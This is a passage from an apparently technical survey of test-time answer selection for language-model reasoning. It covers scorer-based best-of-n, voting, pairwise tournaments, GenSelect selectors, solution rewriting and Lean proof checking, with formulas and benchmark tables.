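The scorer that was best at finding errors was the worst at best-of-8, although the differences in the last column are small. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to best-of-8 being graded only on the final answer. Their generator often reached a right answer through flawed steps, and did so more often on harder problems. A scorer that correctly marks such a solution down may pass over a right answer. The team also found that several existing process scorers gave their lowest step score to the final step, which contains the answer, in over 40% of solutions, so they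 worked much like outcome scorers.

The type of label also affects how to combine the step scores. A scorer trained on continuations estimates the chance of reaching the right answer, so its score for the last step already covers the whole solution. Multiplying the scores would count the same uncertainty several times. In the team's tests, the last score worked best for these scorers, while the product or minimum of the step scores worked better for scorers trained on labels from people or another model.

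For their own scorers, Zhang and colleagues kept only solutions for which the continuations and a judging model gave the same error location. In an earlier trial, this filter kept about 40% of the data. The next table shows best-of-8 accuracy for two generators, again averaged over the seven benchmarks.

| Method | 7B generator | 72B generator |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage (upper limit) | 74.7% | 77.5% |
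| Majority vote | 66.2% | 70.2% |
| Nine other process scorers, 1.5B to 8B | 61.6–64.9% | 67.7–69.5% |
| The team's 7B process scorer | 67.6% | 69.9% |
| The team's 72B process scorer | 69.3% | 70.7% |
| A 72B outcome scorer | 68.9% | 70.8% |

Nine of the 12 scorers did worse than choosing the most common answer, whichever model wrote the solutions. The best scorer closed more than a third of the selection gap for the 7B generator but less than a tenth of it for the 72B generator. A scorer seems to need to be considerably stronger than the model it grades. The outcome scorer came within half a point of the best process scorer, a much smaller difference than Lightman and colleagues found.

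The team also ran best-of-64 with the 7B generator on six benchmarks. The 72B outcome scorer averaged 60.5% and the vote 56.3%, but the scorer did not win on every benchmark. On AIME 2024 it solved 11 of the 30 problems and the vote solved five. On MATH-500 it scored 82.0% and the vote 84.2%. With eight samples, the scorer had beaten the vote on MATH, 88.5% to 87.1%. The two comparisons used different sets of MATH problems, so this is only indirect evidence that the larger pool of samples hurt.

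### A reasoning model as the scorer

A general reasoning model can score solutions without special training. Toshniwal and colleagues gave QwQ-32B a problem and one solution at a time, and told it to check the calculations, the logic and any special cases, then end with yes or no. They sampled several verdicts for each solution. QwQ-32B also generated the solutions, 64 for each of their 256 AIME and HMMT problems.

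| Method | Accuracy | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Trained 72B outcome scorer | 66.8% | 171 |
| Majority vote | 68.4% | 175 |
| QwQ-32B prompted as a scorer | 69.1% | 177 |
| Coverage | 85.2% | 218 |

The trained scorer is the same 72B outcome model that beat voting in the best-of-8 tests. Toshniwal and colleagues attribute its poor result here to a mismatch between its training data and the solutions it graded. They also cite earlier findings that trained scorers perform worse relative to voting as the pool of solutions grows. Both explanations are plausible, but the scorer trailed the vote by only four problems, which could be chance. The prompted model beat the vote by two, so it is not clear that it helped.

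Zhang and colleagues also prompted two models to score solutions by marking each step as right or wrong, and returned the solution with the highest share of right steps. With the 7B generator, this reached 65.3% accuracy using an early version of QwQ and 65.5% using Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, both below the 66.2% for voting. Yet the same QwQ model was much better than the scorer trained on human labels at finding the first error in a solution, with an F1 score of 71.5 against 56.5. One likely reason the method trailed voting is that many solutions tie at 100% right steps. Both teams did better by having the models compare solutions with one another.

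### How a larger pool favours overrated solutions

Suppose a model solves a problem 5% of the time, and a scorer ranks every correct solution above nearly every wrong one. The exception is one sample in 1,000, which is wrong but gets a higher score than any correct solution. Call this share $\delta$. Best-of-n is right if the pool contains no overrated solution and at least one correct one, which has probability

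$$(1-\delta)^n - (1-\delta-p)^n$$

| Samples | Coverage | Best-of-n accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 8 | 34% | 33% |
| 32 | 81% | 78% |
| 100 | 99% | 90% |
| 400 | 100% | 67% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 37% |

Accuracy peaks at 91% with 77 samples and then falls towards zero. At first, extra samples mostly help by adding a correct solution where the pool had none. Later the pool nearly always contains a correct solution, so extra samples only raise the chance of drawing a wrong solution that is scored too highly. The curve has the same shape as the one Cobbe and colleagues measured.

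If the best correct solutions and the overrated wrong ones share the same top score, accuracy settles at the proportion of top-scored solutions that are correct, rather than falling to zero. Either way, the result in a large pool depends on the few solutions with the highest scores, and a scorer's average accuracy is a poor guide to how well it scores those.

A scorer with a given average error can overrate solutions by more as the pool grows, because larger pools tend to include rarer solutions. Let $\varepsilon^2$ be the scorer's mean squared error over the generator's solutions, with scores from 0 to 1. A solution that appears on average once in $n$ samples contributes $1/n$ of its squared error to that mean, so the scorer can overrate it by as much as $\varepsilon\sqrt{n}$ without raising the mean squared error above $\varepsilon^2$. If $\varepsilon^2$ is 0.001, this limit is 0.1 for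 a solution that appears once in ten samples, about 0.3 for once in 100, and 1, the whole scale, for once in 1,000.

*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) proves that this can happen by constructing cases in which best-of-n falls short of the best possible result by at least about $0.17\,\varepsilon\sqrt{n}$, a loss that grows with the square root of the number of samples. Di, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-Majority*, prove a similar bound and add that best-of-n can also fail badly when $n$ is below $1/p$, because the pool may contain no correct solution.

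A good choice of $n$ is therefore around $1/p$. The loss is then of the order of $\varepsilon/\sqrt{p}$, which Di and colleagues show is about the lowest that any selection method can guarantee in the worst case. In practice, $p$ is unknown and varies from problem to problem. Twenty samples suit a problem with $p = 0.05$, but are too few for one with $p = 0.001$ and more than an easy problem needs.

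If the scorer is unreliable, voting is safer for large pools when the most common answer is correct, because a rare wrong answer cannot win, however convincing it looks.

### Sampling until a scorer accepts

Some systems use the scorer as a gate. They sample one solution at a time and return the first one that the scorer accepts. Let $a$ be the share of correct solutions it accepts and $b$ the share of wrong ones. The chance that the returned solution is correct is

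$$\Pr(\text{correct}\mid\text{accepted}) = \frac{pa}{pa+(1-p)b}$$

With $p = 0.05$, $a = 0.9$ and $b = 0.1$, this is $0.045/(0.045+0.095)$, or 32%. The scorer accepts 14% of solutions, so the system stops after about seven samples on average. Drawing more samples does not help, because a pool of 1,000 would contain around 140 accepted solutions, of which about 45 are correct, and the scorer cannot separate them from the other 95.

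Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, point out that this ceiling holds for any compute budget. How high it is depends mostly on $p$ and $b$:

| Chance that one sample is correct | Accepted answer is right, if 10% of wrong solutions pass | Accepted answer is right, if 1% pass |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90% | 99% |
| 20% | 69% | 96% |
| 5% | 32% | 83% |
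| 1% | 8% | 48% |

Accepting more of the correct solutions helps little, because rejecting a correct solution only means drawing more samples. If the scorer accepted all of them instead of 90%, the share of accepted solutions that are correct would rise only from 32% to 34%. Halving the share of wrong solutions that pass would instead raise it to 49%. An exact proof checker passes no wrong solutions, so every accepted solution is correct, however small $p$ is.

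Running the scorer twice and requiring it to accept the solution both times would raise the 32% to 81% if the two verdicts were independent. The verdicts are probably not independent, because a wrong solution that looks convincing on one reading is likely to look convincing on the next.

Stroebl and colleagues tested the idea on programming problems, using a benchmark's original tests to accept programs and a much larger set of tests to check which programs worked. Weaker models' accepted programs were wrong more often. Even with unlimited attempts, several models could not have matched the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-4o on a single attempt.

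The team then counted a correct program as a gain of 1, a wrong accepted program as a loss and no program as zero. When the loss was 4, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models tested. This follows from the formula, because a model solves its easy problems in the first few attempts. The problems still open after that have a low $p$, so what the scorer accepts on them is mostly wrong. With a loss of 4, an accepted answer is worth returning only if it is right more than 80% of the time. Most mathematics benchmarks give a wrong answer the same zero as no answer, so this loss does not appear in their scores.

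### Scores as weights in a vote

The scores can also serve as weights in a vote. As the pool of chains grows, the winner is the answer with the largest product of frequency and average score, so a single overrated chain has almost no influence.

In the 5% example, a plain vote returns the correct answer only if no wrong answer accounts for more than about 5% of the wrong chains. If only the accepted chains vote, the correct answer gets 45 of every 140 votes and wrong answers get 95, so the correct answer wins unless more than 47% of those 95 go to the same wrong answer. This assumes that the scorer accepts all wrong answers equally often. It probably accepts plausible mistakes more often than obvious ones, which would reduce the gain.

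The evidence for weighting votes by a scorer's ratings is mixed, as it is for confidence weights. Toshniwal and colleagues found that weighting votes by a trained scorer's ratings worked better than returning the top-scored solution. Lightman and colleagues tried it with their process scorer and saw no noticeable improvement. Both results would make sense if weighting mainly protects against a scorer's mistakes, since the process scorer was already much better than a vote on the problems it was tested on.

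Cobbe and colleagues used the ranking to choose which solutions to include in a vote. With 100 samples, a vote among the top three to five worked best, and with 3,200 samples, the best number was about 30. One would expect this if the larger pool had more overrated solutions near the top.

Di and colleagues reverse the order in their method, Best-of-Majority, which first drops every answer that occurs too rarely and then returns the highest-scored one that remains. In the example with one overrated sample in 1,000, a 1% cutoff would remove the overrated answer from a large pool and keep the correct one, which makes up 5%. Common wrong answers survive the cutoff, but if a scorer has a low average error, its scores for them cannot be far off. Di and colleagues prove that the method's worst-case loss does not grow with the number of samples, and report that it beat both voting and best-of-n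 on mathematics problems. However, the cutoff also removes correct answers that the model rarely reaches, which are the ones a scorer could help most with.

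## Comparing solutions with each other

A system can show a model several solutions to the same problem and ask which is best, instead of scoring each one separately. A model that picks the better of two solutions is a pairwise judge, and a series of these comparisons that narrows a pool to one solution is a tournament. A tournament can return an answer that only one chain reached, so, like best-of-n, it is limited by coverage rather than by the voting ceiling.

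### Why a comparison can be easier than a score

In the counting problem from the first section, a chain that ends in 233 counts the multiples correctly and subtracts the 33 shared ones once, which is the standard formula for counting numbers divisible by 6 or by 10. A scorer that reads this chain alone sees correct arithmetic and a familiar method, and has to notice unprompted that the problem excludes numbers divisible by both. A chain that ends in 200 differs in one step, so a judge comparing the two only has to decide which version of that step fits the problem.

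Guan and Du (2026), in *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection*, report a comparison of two solutions to an HMMT problem. The problem asks how many ways the numbers 1 to 7 can be arranged around a circle so that no two neighbours have a product above 20, with rotations counted as different. One solution finds eight arrangements with the 7 in a fixed place and stops. The other multiplies by the seven places where the 7 can go and gets the correct answer, 56. Of five judges with different instructions, four chose the second solution. The fifth, which looked only at the handling of units, had no preference.

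A model that compares solutions also doesn't have to decide how good a solution must be to pass. A model that judges each solution with a yes or no does, and it tends to set the standard too low. *OpenDeepThink* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026) tested Gemini 3.1 Pro on 500 pairs of programs written for olympiad problems. The model was right 86% of the time when it compared programs and 59% when it judged them singly. When judging singly, it recognized most working programs but also accepted many broken ones.

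Hanneke, Wang and Xu (2026), in *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards*, construct a case in which comparing solutions works but judging each one as correct or incorrect does not. The solutions to every problem have a known order of quality, and all those above some cut-off are correct, but the cut-off varies unpredictably from problem to problem. A yes-or-no scorer can therefore only guess whether borderline solutions are correct, while a comparison can find the best solution from the order alone. Hanneke and colleagues leave open whether a scorer that gives graded scores would avoid this difficulty. Most of the trained scorers in the previous section give graded scores, so the example explains their failures less well than it explains those of yes-or-no judging.

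The order in which solutions are listed can affect a model's choice between them, a problem that doesn't arise when it scores each one separately. When GPT-5-mini compared solutions to HMMT problems in Guan and Du's tests, it chose the first one listed only 35% of the time. Guan and Du therefore run every comparison twice, with the order swapped, which doubles the number of calls. If the two verdicts disagree, they pick a solution at random.

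### What each format costs

Single elimination compares solutions in pairs, and the winners meet in the next round until one is left. Every match removes one solution, so $n$ solutions take $n-1$ matches in about $\log_2 n$ rounds. Matches within a round can run in parallel, but each round can start only after the previous one finishes.

In a round robin, the system compares every pair of solutions and returns the solution with the most wins. This takes $n(n-1)/2$ comparisons for $n$ solutions, all of which can run at once.

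Zhou and colleagues use a cheaper relative of the round robin, in which each solution meets only a few random opponents. Counting wins would then be unfair, because some solutions draw stronger opponents than others. They fit a Bradley–Terry model instead, which gives each solution a strength $s$ and assumes

$$\Pr(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_i-s_j)}}$$

A solution whose strength is 1 higher than another's has a 73% chance of beating it, and one whose strength is 2 higher has an 88% chance. A program finds the strengths that make the observed results most probable, counting a tie as half a win for each side. The system then returns the solution with the highest strength.

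A model can also read more than two solutions in one call. The next table compares the formats for a pool of 64 solutions, with one verdict per match.

| Format | Judge calls | Rounds in sequence |
|---|---|---|
| Single elimination in pairs | 63 | 6 |
| Round robin | 2,016 | 1 |
| Ten random opponents each, Bradley–Terry ranking | 320 | 1 |
| Four groups of 16, then the four winners | 5 | 2 |

The delay matters because a reasoning model may think for minutes about each match. Zhou and colleagues measured a median of about 200 seconds per call for Gemini 3.1 Pro on programming problems. At that speed, if the system can run every call in a round at the same time, one round takes a little over three minutes and six rounds take 20 minutes.

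Whether a full round robin is worth the extra matches seems to depend on the task. *Reward Reasoning Model* (2025) describes a pairwise judge trained by reinforcement learning on about 420,000 pairs of responses. The judge reasons about both responses, then earns +1 for preferring the right one and −1 otherwise. When the 32-billion-parameter version chose among eight solutions to each MATH problem, single elimination reached 90.0% with seven matches per problem, and a round robin reached 90.3% with 28. Guan and Du found a wider gap on 300 questions about legal chess moves, where single elimination scored 70.0% and a round robin 75.7%, with coverage at 80%.

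According to Guan and Du, PairJudge RM (2025) also selects solutions to mathematics problems through a knockout tournament, using a judge trained on the PairJudge-432K dataset. *Reward Reasoning Model* reports a large lead for its trained judge over other judges. Given 32 candidate solutions per MATH problem, its 32-billion-parameter judge returned a correct one 89.8% of the time, compared with 56.9% for GPT-4o in the same role. The paper gives no result for a plain vote over the final answers, so its tests don't show how much a tournament gains over voting.

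### How a correct solution gets through a bracket

Let $c$ be the chance that a solution entering a round is correct, and $q$ the chance that the judge prefers the correct solution when exactly one of the two is correct. The winner of a match is correct if both solutions were, or if one was and the judge chose it:

$$c' = c^2 + 2c(1-c)q = c + c(1-c)(2q-1)$$

The second form shows that every round raises $c$ as long as $q$ is above one half, however small $c$ is. Starting from $c = 0.5$ with $q = 0.8$, the chance of a correct winner is 65% after one round, 79% after two and 89% after three.

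| Solutions in the bracket | Winner correct, if c = 50% | Winner correct, if c = 5% | Coverage, if c = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 65% | 8% | 10% |
| 8 | 89% | 19% | 34% |
| 64 | 99% | 54% | 96% |

In the counting problem, 37.5% of chains reach the correct answer, 200, and 50% reach 233, so a large vote almost always returns 233. A bracket whose judge has $q = 0.8$ would instead return 200 with probability 52% after one round, 67% after two and 80% after three. The wrong answer enters the bracket more often, but how common it is does not affect the result of a match.

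When correct solutions are rare, a bracket often eliminates all of them. A lone correct solution among 64 has to win six matches in a row, which happens only 26% of the time at $q = 0.8$ and 74% of the time at $q = 0.95$.

A round robin is far less sensitive to judging errors. The lone correct solution would win about 50 of its 63 matches. If the judge picked at random between two wrong solutions, a typical wrong one would win about 31 and the luckiest about 40, so the correct solution would nearly always finish first. Hanneke and colleagues prove a related result that needs no assumption about how the judge chooses between two wrong solutions. Suppose the pool contains $B$ wrong solutions and at least one correct one, and the judge gets every mixed pair right. Each correct solution then wins at least $B$ matches. A wrong one can beat only other wrong ones, so it wins at most $B-1$, and the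 overall winner is correct.

Real judges make mistakes, and the best-known guarantee allows for them. As Guan and Du summarize it, Chen, Pan and colleagues showed in *Provable Scaling Laws for the Test-Time Compute of Large Language Models* (2025) that a knockout's failure rate can shrink towards zero if the model has some chance of solving the problem and the judge does better than a coin flip. This is plausible given the recursion, because more samples mean more rounds and every round moves $c$ closer to 1. The system can also ask the judge several times per match. With $q = 0.8$, the majority of five independent verdicts is right 94% of the time, and the lone correct solution among 64 then survives 70% of the time.

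### Errors that the judge repeats

The guarantee fails if the judge makes the same mistake each time it compares the same pair. Five verdicts are then no more reliable than one, and a bracket of any size can select the wrong solution.

*Reward Reasoning Model* reports the accuracy of two judges on pairs of MATH solutions. The smaller judge, with 7 billion parameters, was right on 88.0% of pairs with one verdict and on 90.5% with a majority of five. If its errors had been independent, the majority would have been right 98.6% of the time. The larger judge went from 94.3% to 95.4%, but would have reached 99.8% with independent errors. Most of the errors therefore come from pairs that the judge consistently gets wrong, and asking the same model again seldom corrects them.

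Persistent errors do the most damage when they favour a few persuasive wrong solutions. In the previous section's example, a model solves a problem 5% of the time, and one sample in 1,000 is wrong but looks better than any correct solution. A judge fooled only by those samples is right on 99.9% of pairs that contain one correct and one wrong solution. If its errors were spread randomly across pairs, a bracket of 1,024 solutions would return a correct one over 99.9% of the time. But a persuasive wrong solution wins every match against a correct one, so the bracket succeeds only if the pool contains no such solution, which happens 36% of the time. Best-of-n loses accuracy in large pools for the same reason, and comparing solutions in pairs does not prevent it.

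The mathematics also keeps $q$ constant from round to round, which is optimistic for the same reason. Wrong solutions that reach the last rounds have often beaten correct ones in earlier rounds, so they are harder to reject than the average wrong solution.

### Reading many solutions in one call

Toshniwal and colleagues avoid long tournament brackets with a method called GenSelect, which puts up to 16 solutions into one prompt and asks a reasoning model for the number of the best one. The prompt tells the model to group the solutions by final answer, look for contradictions between the groups, rule out solutions with clear errors and compare the rest. The model reads a summary of each chain because full chains use far more tokens and brought no significant benefit in early experiments. They stop at 16 solutions because QwQ-32B can handle only about 41,000 tokens at once, including its own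 reasoning.

For larger pools, GenSelect runs a knockout between groups. With 64 solutions, it picks a winner from each of four groups of 16, and a fifth call picks among the four winners. The test used the 64 QwQ-32B chains per problem from earlier sections, where coverage was 85.2% and the vote scored 68.4%, with QwQ-32B as its own judge. One run of GenSelect scored 72.1%. Eight runs, with a vote among the answers they picked, scored 73.4%. That is 13 more problems than the plain vote solved, out of a possible 43 where the pool contained a correct answer but the vote missed it.

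Comparing two solutions at a time gave no advantage over comparing 16. Whether each call compared two, four, eight or 16 solutions, single runs scored between 72.1% and 72.6%, and repeated runs between 73.0% and 73.4%. A judge that reads 16 solutions apparently finds the contradictions as well as one that reads two, so five long calls can replace 63 short ones.

DeepSeek-R1-0528 gained less from selecting among its own solutions, scoring 87.1% against 84.0% for the vote. The entire gain came from HMMT and a single AIME 2025 problem. On AIME 2024, GenSelect and the vote both scored 93.3%.

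The same NVIDIA group also trained models for the task. *AIMO-2 Winning Solution* (Moshkov, Hanley and colleagues, 2025) describes how the group won the second AI Mathematical Olympiad contest, solving 34 of 50 problems. They built each training example from 2 to 16 solution summaries, with at least one correct and one wrong, had QwQ-32B choose among them, and kept the roughly 566,000 examples in which it chose correctly. To save compute, they trained the models to write a short comparison of at most 2,048 tokens instead of a long chain of reasoning, which lowered accuracy by one or two points. Because of the contest's time limit, the winning entry did not use GenSelect.

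In their later tests, the trained selectors mostly matched the vote on AIME and beat it on harder sets. The 32-billion-parameter model, which could also run code while solving, scored 73.5% on HMMT with GenSelect and 70.9% with a vote over 64 solutions. On 975 mathematics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions across many subjects, it scored 15.7% with GenSelect and 12.5% with the vote.

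The selector also became unstable when given more than 32 solutions, which Moshkov and colleagues attribute to the prompt no longer holding the whole pool. Instead of running a knockout, they drew random sets of 16 solutions from the pool and took a vote over the selections. An answer that only two of 64 solutions reach appears in 44% of such sets, so even a selector that always recognized it would pick it less than half the time. Selection can add the most for such rare answers, because voting on the solutions directly cannot find them. The group knockout used for QwQ-32B avoids this problem by showing the selector every solution.

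### Training a small selector

Using a large reasoning model as a judge takes a lot of compute. In *Learning Generative Selection for Best-of-N*, Toshniwal, Ficek and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B, a model with only 1.7 billion parameters, to do the same work. They chose 37,000 problems that the model solved less than half the time and built sets of 2 to 16 of its solutions, at most half of them correct. They then used reinforcement learning to reward the model for picking a correct solution. A program had already checked every solution, so training required no further checking.

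The table shows accuracy when the selectors choose among eight solutions. The selector scores are averages over eight runs.

| Solutions written by | Contest | Coverage | Vote | 1.7B selector, untrained | 1.7B selector, trained | 8B selector, untrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | AIME 2025 | 60.0% | 52.6% | 38.3% | 54.2% | 55.4% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | HMMT 2025 | 53.3% | 25.0% | 26.7% | 36.3% | 38.8% |
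| Qwen3-8B | AIME 2025 | 86.7% | 76.7% | 72.9% | 78.3% | 78.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | HMMT 2025 | 56.7% | 50.0% | 46.3% | 56.3% | 55.8% |

Without training, the small model did worse than a vote on three of the four rows. Training brought it close to an untrained model five times its size, even on solutions from Qwen3-8B, which it had not seen in training. On HMMT, the trained model recovered nearly all of the selection gap for the 8B solutions. On AIME 2025, it beat the vote by less than two points, or about half a problem, which is well within the variation between runs.

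### Comparing one aspect at a time

Guan and Du have a judge compare two solutions using several prompts instead of the single question "which is better?" For mathematics, five prompts cover overall quality and clarity, mistakes, command of the subject, special cases, and units. Each prompt gives a vote for one solution or for neither. The solution with more votes advances, and ties are broken at random. A bracket of eight solutions has seven matches, so running the five prompts with each pair in both orders takes 70 judge calls. The judges are smaller than the models that wrote the solutions. Gemini-2.5-Flash judges solutions from Gemini-3.1-Pro, and GPT-5-mini judges those from GPT-5.2.

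They compared this with a vote, a trained scorer and three controls. The first control judges each solution on its own, yes or no, on the same five aspects. The other two keep the tournament but use only the general question, asked once per match in one control and five times in the other. They tested on 150 AIME problems from 2022 to 2026 and 93 HMMT problems from 2025 and 2026.

| Method, eight solutions | Gemini-3.1-Pro, AIME | Gemini-3.1-Pro, HMMT | GPT-5.2, AIME | GPT-5.2, HMMT |
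|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vote | 96.7% | 50.5% | 66.0% | 26.9% |
| Trained scorer | 97.3% | 50.5% | 68.0% | 30.1% |
| Five aspects, yes or no | 96.7% | 50.5% | 78.0% | 36.6% |
| Tournament, general question once | 94.7% | 47.3% | 66.7% | 28.0% |
| Tournament, general question five times | 95.3% | 49.5% | 69.3% | 31.2% |
| Tournament, five aspects | 98.0% | 54.8% | 82.7% | 39.8% |

A tournament with a general judge did worse than counting answers on Gemini's solutions and slightly better on GPT-5.2's. Asking the general question five times added one to three points, while asking five different questions added much more. A judge asked the same question about the same pair of solutions tends to repeat its errors, whereas prompts about different things are less likely to fail on the same pair.

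Gemini's gain on HMMT is four problems out of 93, with a 95% confidence interval from one percentage point to nearly nine. Across five random draws of the bracket, its HMMT score ranged from 53.8% to 58.1%, a spread as wide as the gain, though even the lowest score beat the vote. On AIME, where the vote already scored 96.7%, the method solved two more problems, which could be chance.

The gains for GPT-5.2 are far larger, at 17 points on AIME and 13 on HMMT. But GPT-5.2 probably ran with little reasoning here, because its scores are low for its generation. GPT-5 on its own scored 95% on AIME 2025 in the tests by Balunovic and colleagues. The method may help less when the model reasons at length.

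When one of the two solutions was correct, the panel preferred it in 78% to 92% of matches across the mathematics sets, a set of multiple-choice questions and the chess task, and in 83% to 90% on mathematics alone. At those rates, a bracket of eight works well if several solutions are correct. Guan and Du found that several usually were correct on the problems their models could solve at all.

They also sorted the failures by cause, using pools of 16 solutions. On HMMT, Gemini had no correct solution in the pool for 34.4% of problems, and the tournament failed to select a correct one that was there for 6.5%. For GPT-5.2, the figures were 57.0% and 1.1%. Better comparison could recover only one more of the 93 problems for GPT-5.2, because almost all of its failures had no correct solution in the pool.

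The tournament's extra compute goes mostly to processing input. For eight solutions, it needs 70 calls with two solutions in each, while the yes-or-no version of the panel needs 40 calls with one solution in each. The tournament also takes longer because its rounds run one after another, whereas the yes-or-no calls can all run at once.

### A scorer that beat both tournaments

Comparing solutions is not always better than scoring them. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues, 2025) tested both methods on full written proofs, which have no final answer to vote on. OpenAI's o3 wrote 16 proofs for each of 29 competition problems from 2025, and human experts marked all 464 on the olympiad scale of 0 to 7. The selectors, which also ran on o3, then tried to pick the best proof from pools of up to 16.

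ProofGrader scores a proof from 0 to 7 using a reference solution and a marking scheme for the problem. It does this five times and takes the median. With 16 proofs per problem, the ones it chose averaged 4.14 points by experts' marks. Always choosing the best proof would have averaged 4.62, and a scorer that only labelled proofs "correct" or "incorrect" reached 2.48. Single-elimination and round-robin tournaments between proofs both improved on an average proof, but ProofGrader beat them at every pool size.

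This result conflicts with the tests on final answers less than it seems to. The yes-or-no scorer failed badly here too. A mark out of seven can separate an adequate proof from an excellent one, which is much of the benefit of comparing them. The marking scheme matters even more than the seven-point scale. Without any reference material, o3 overrated weak proofs by an average of 1.7 points, and its choices from the pool were clearly worse. A marking scheme requires a known solution, which a system doesn't have for a new problem. ProofGrader is therefore good evidence that a strong scorer makes tournaments unnecessary when someone has already solved the problem, as in marking a contest or producing training data.

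Ma and colleagues also describe pairwise methods as needing much more compute than scoring. This is true of the round robin, which takes 120 comparisons for 16 proofs, while scoring them takes 80 runs of ProofGrader, but a single bracket takes only 15 comparisons.

### Writing a new solution from the candidates

Every method described so far returns one of the solutions in the pool. A model that reads several solutions could also write a new one, combining a correct first half from one chain with a correct second half from another, so its accuracy could in principle exceed coverage. AggLM (2025) is trained to do this with reinforcement learning. It reads a set of solutions, reconciles them and writes a final answer, and it is rewarded when that answer is correct. Its training mixes problems that most of the solutions get right with problems that only a minority get right, so that the model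 does not learn to follow the majority blindly or to distrust it.

Toshniwal, Ficek and colleagues chose to train a model to select a solution rather than write a new one, partly because Qi and colleagues had found, in *Learning to Reason Across Parallel Samples for LLM Reasoning* (2025), that synthesized answers often amount to a copy of one of the inputs. Training a selector also takes less checking, because a program can mark a fixed set of solutions once, whereas it has to check every newly written answer.

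Zhou and colleagues use comparisons to guide the rewriting. Their system, OpenDeepThink, starts with 20 solutions and compares each with four others chosen at random. The judge explains every verdict, which produces a list of criticisms for each solution. After a Bradley–Terry ranking, the system discards the bottom quarter, keeps unchanged copies of the top quarter, and has the model rewrite the top three quarters using the criticisms. The model may also start again from a different idea. The system does this three times, then produces a final ranking by comparing each solution with ten others. The whole process takes about 285 calls in eight sequential rounds, or about 27 minutes.

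The main tests were on competitive programming. On the 64 hardest problems, the share of working solutions in the pool rose from 11% to 36%. The returned solution worked on 50% of the problems, compared with 23% when the original 20 solutions were ranked without rewriting. At least one of those 20 worked on 50% of the problems, so rewriting and ranking together did as well as a perfect selector would have done on the first pool. To test how much comparing solutions contributed, a rival system was given about the same number of calls, but it revised its own solutions over six rounds and judged them one at a time instead of in matches. Its pool was nearly as good, with 33% working solutions, but it returned a working one on 41% of the problems.

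Evidence on mathematics is thin. On 34 mathematics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, accuracy rose from 56% to 61% after two rounds of rewriting, a difference of one or two questions. In the humanities and social sciences, where the judge had no firm standard of correctness, accuracy fell from 75% to 50%, though on only eight questions. Rewriting also did little for problems the model could not already solve. Two weaker Gemini models failed 17 programming problems in all of their first 20 attempts, and the share of working solutions to each problem stayed at or below 5% in every later round.

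## Proofs and exact checking

Voting requires answers that a program can compare, and proofs don't provide them. If a competition asks for a proof that some equation has no whole-number solutions, every attempt ends with the same conclusion, whether or not its argument is correct, so a vote on the conclusions can't identify the valid proofs. Comparing the texts doesn't help, because two valid proofs may use different methods and share almost no lines.

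A system that samples proofs therefore has to check the reasoning itself. It can use a human or model grader, or a program that verifies every logical step. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) reports that models trained only on final answers often accept invalid proofs, even ones with obvious flaws.

### What a formal checker changes

In the programming language Lean, an author writes both a theorem and its proof as code, and a small core program called the kernel checks that each step follows from Lean's logical rules. The kernel is a sound checker, which means that it accepts no invalid proof. Let $r$ be the chance that one sample contains a proof that Lean accepts. A system that returns the first accepted proof succeeds with probability

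$$1-(1-r)^k$$

after $k$ samples. This is the coverage formula with $r$ in place of $p$, so the selection gap is zero. Whatever an extra sample adds to coverage it also adds to accuracy, and a bigger pool brings no risk of returning a persuasive wrong proof.

However, $r$ is usually well below the chance of a correct proof in ordinary prose, because the model has to spell out every step in code. *Proof or Bluff?* (2025) objects that formal checking can reject an otherwise valid proof over a minor error. That is a serious drawback for marking a competition, where a nearly complete proof earns most of the points. It matters less for sampling, where the model can try again after a rejected proof.

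Suppose a model proves a theorem correctly in 5% of its attempts and turns one in five of those proofs into Lean code that passes, so $r$ is 1%. The table compares Lean checking with a model grader that accepts 90% of correct proofs and 1% of wrong ones. Each system returns the first proof accepted.

| Samples | Correct proof returned, using the grader | Correct proof returned, using Lean |
|---|---|---|
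| 8 | 30% | 8% |
| 64 | 80% | 47% |
| 300 | 83% | 95% |
| 1,000 | 83% | almost 100% |

The grader does better in small pools because it accepts most correct proofs. It levels off at 83%, the ceiling derived earlier for a scorer this strict, and Lean overtakes it after about 175 samples. If the model cannot write a proof that Lean accepts, $r$ is zero and more sampling does not help.

### The formal statement and the cost of formalizing

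The kernel checks that a proof establishes the theorem as written in Lean, but it cannot check whether that theorem matches the problem somebody meant to translate. *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, a blog post by the company noze, says that kernel checking moves trust from the model to the kernel and leaves a person only the formal statement to read.

In the counting problem from the first section, the correct answer is 200 and the common wrong answer is 233. If the Lean translation of the problem leaves out the words "but not both", Lean would accept a proof of 233 and could never accept one of 200, because exactly 233 of the numbers are divisible by 6 or by 10. More samples can't fix this, because every sample tries to prove the same mistranslated statement. More samples can even make matters worse if a translation error gives a hard theorem contradictory assumptions.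 Anything can be proved from a contradiction, so Lean will accept a proof even if only one sample in a thousand exploits it.

Formalizing also takes compute. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, from August 2026, describes how the model found the arguments, people used the same model to prepare manuscripts, and the model then formalized each argument in Lean. OpenAI estimated that the tokens needed to find the solutions cost roughly $2,000, excluding the formalizing. Willison (2026) pointed out that the announcement gave no count of the problems on which OpenAI had spent money without finding a solution.

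Filtering proofs with a grader first can reduce the number of formalization attempts. Suppose the 5% model is paired with a weaker grader that accepts 90% of correct proofs and 10% of wrong ones, and that the model can formalize any correct proof. Formalizing only the accepted samples takes about three attempts per success on average, compared with 20 for formalizing every sample, though the model must draw about 22 samples instead of 20. About two thirds of the accepted proofs would be wrong, but checking in Lean removes those errors.

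### Best of 32 at the 2025 olympiad

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) sets six proof problems worth seven points each. Balunovic and colleagues tested six models on the 2025 problems soon after their release. For each problem, a model wrote 32 proofs and judged them in a knockout bracket to select one. The team ran the whole procedure four times, and two human graders independently marked each selected proof.

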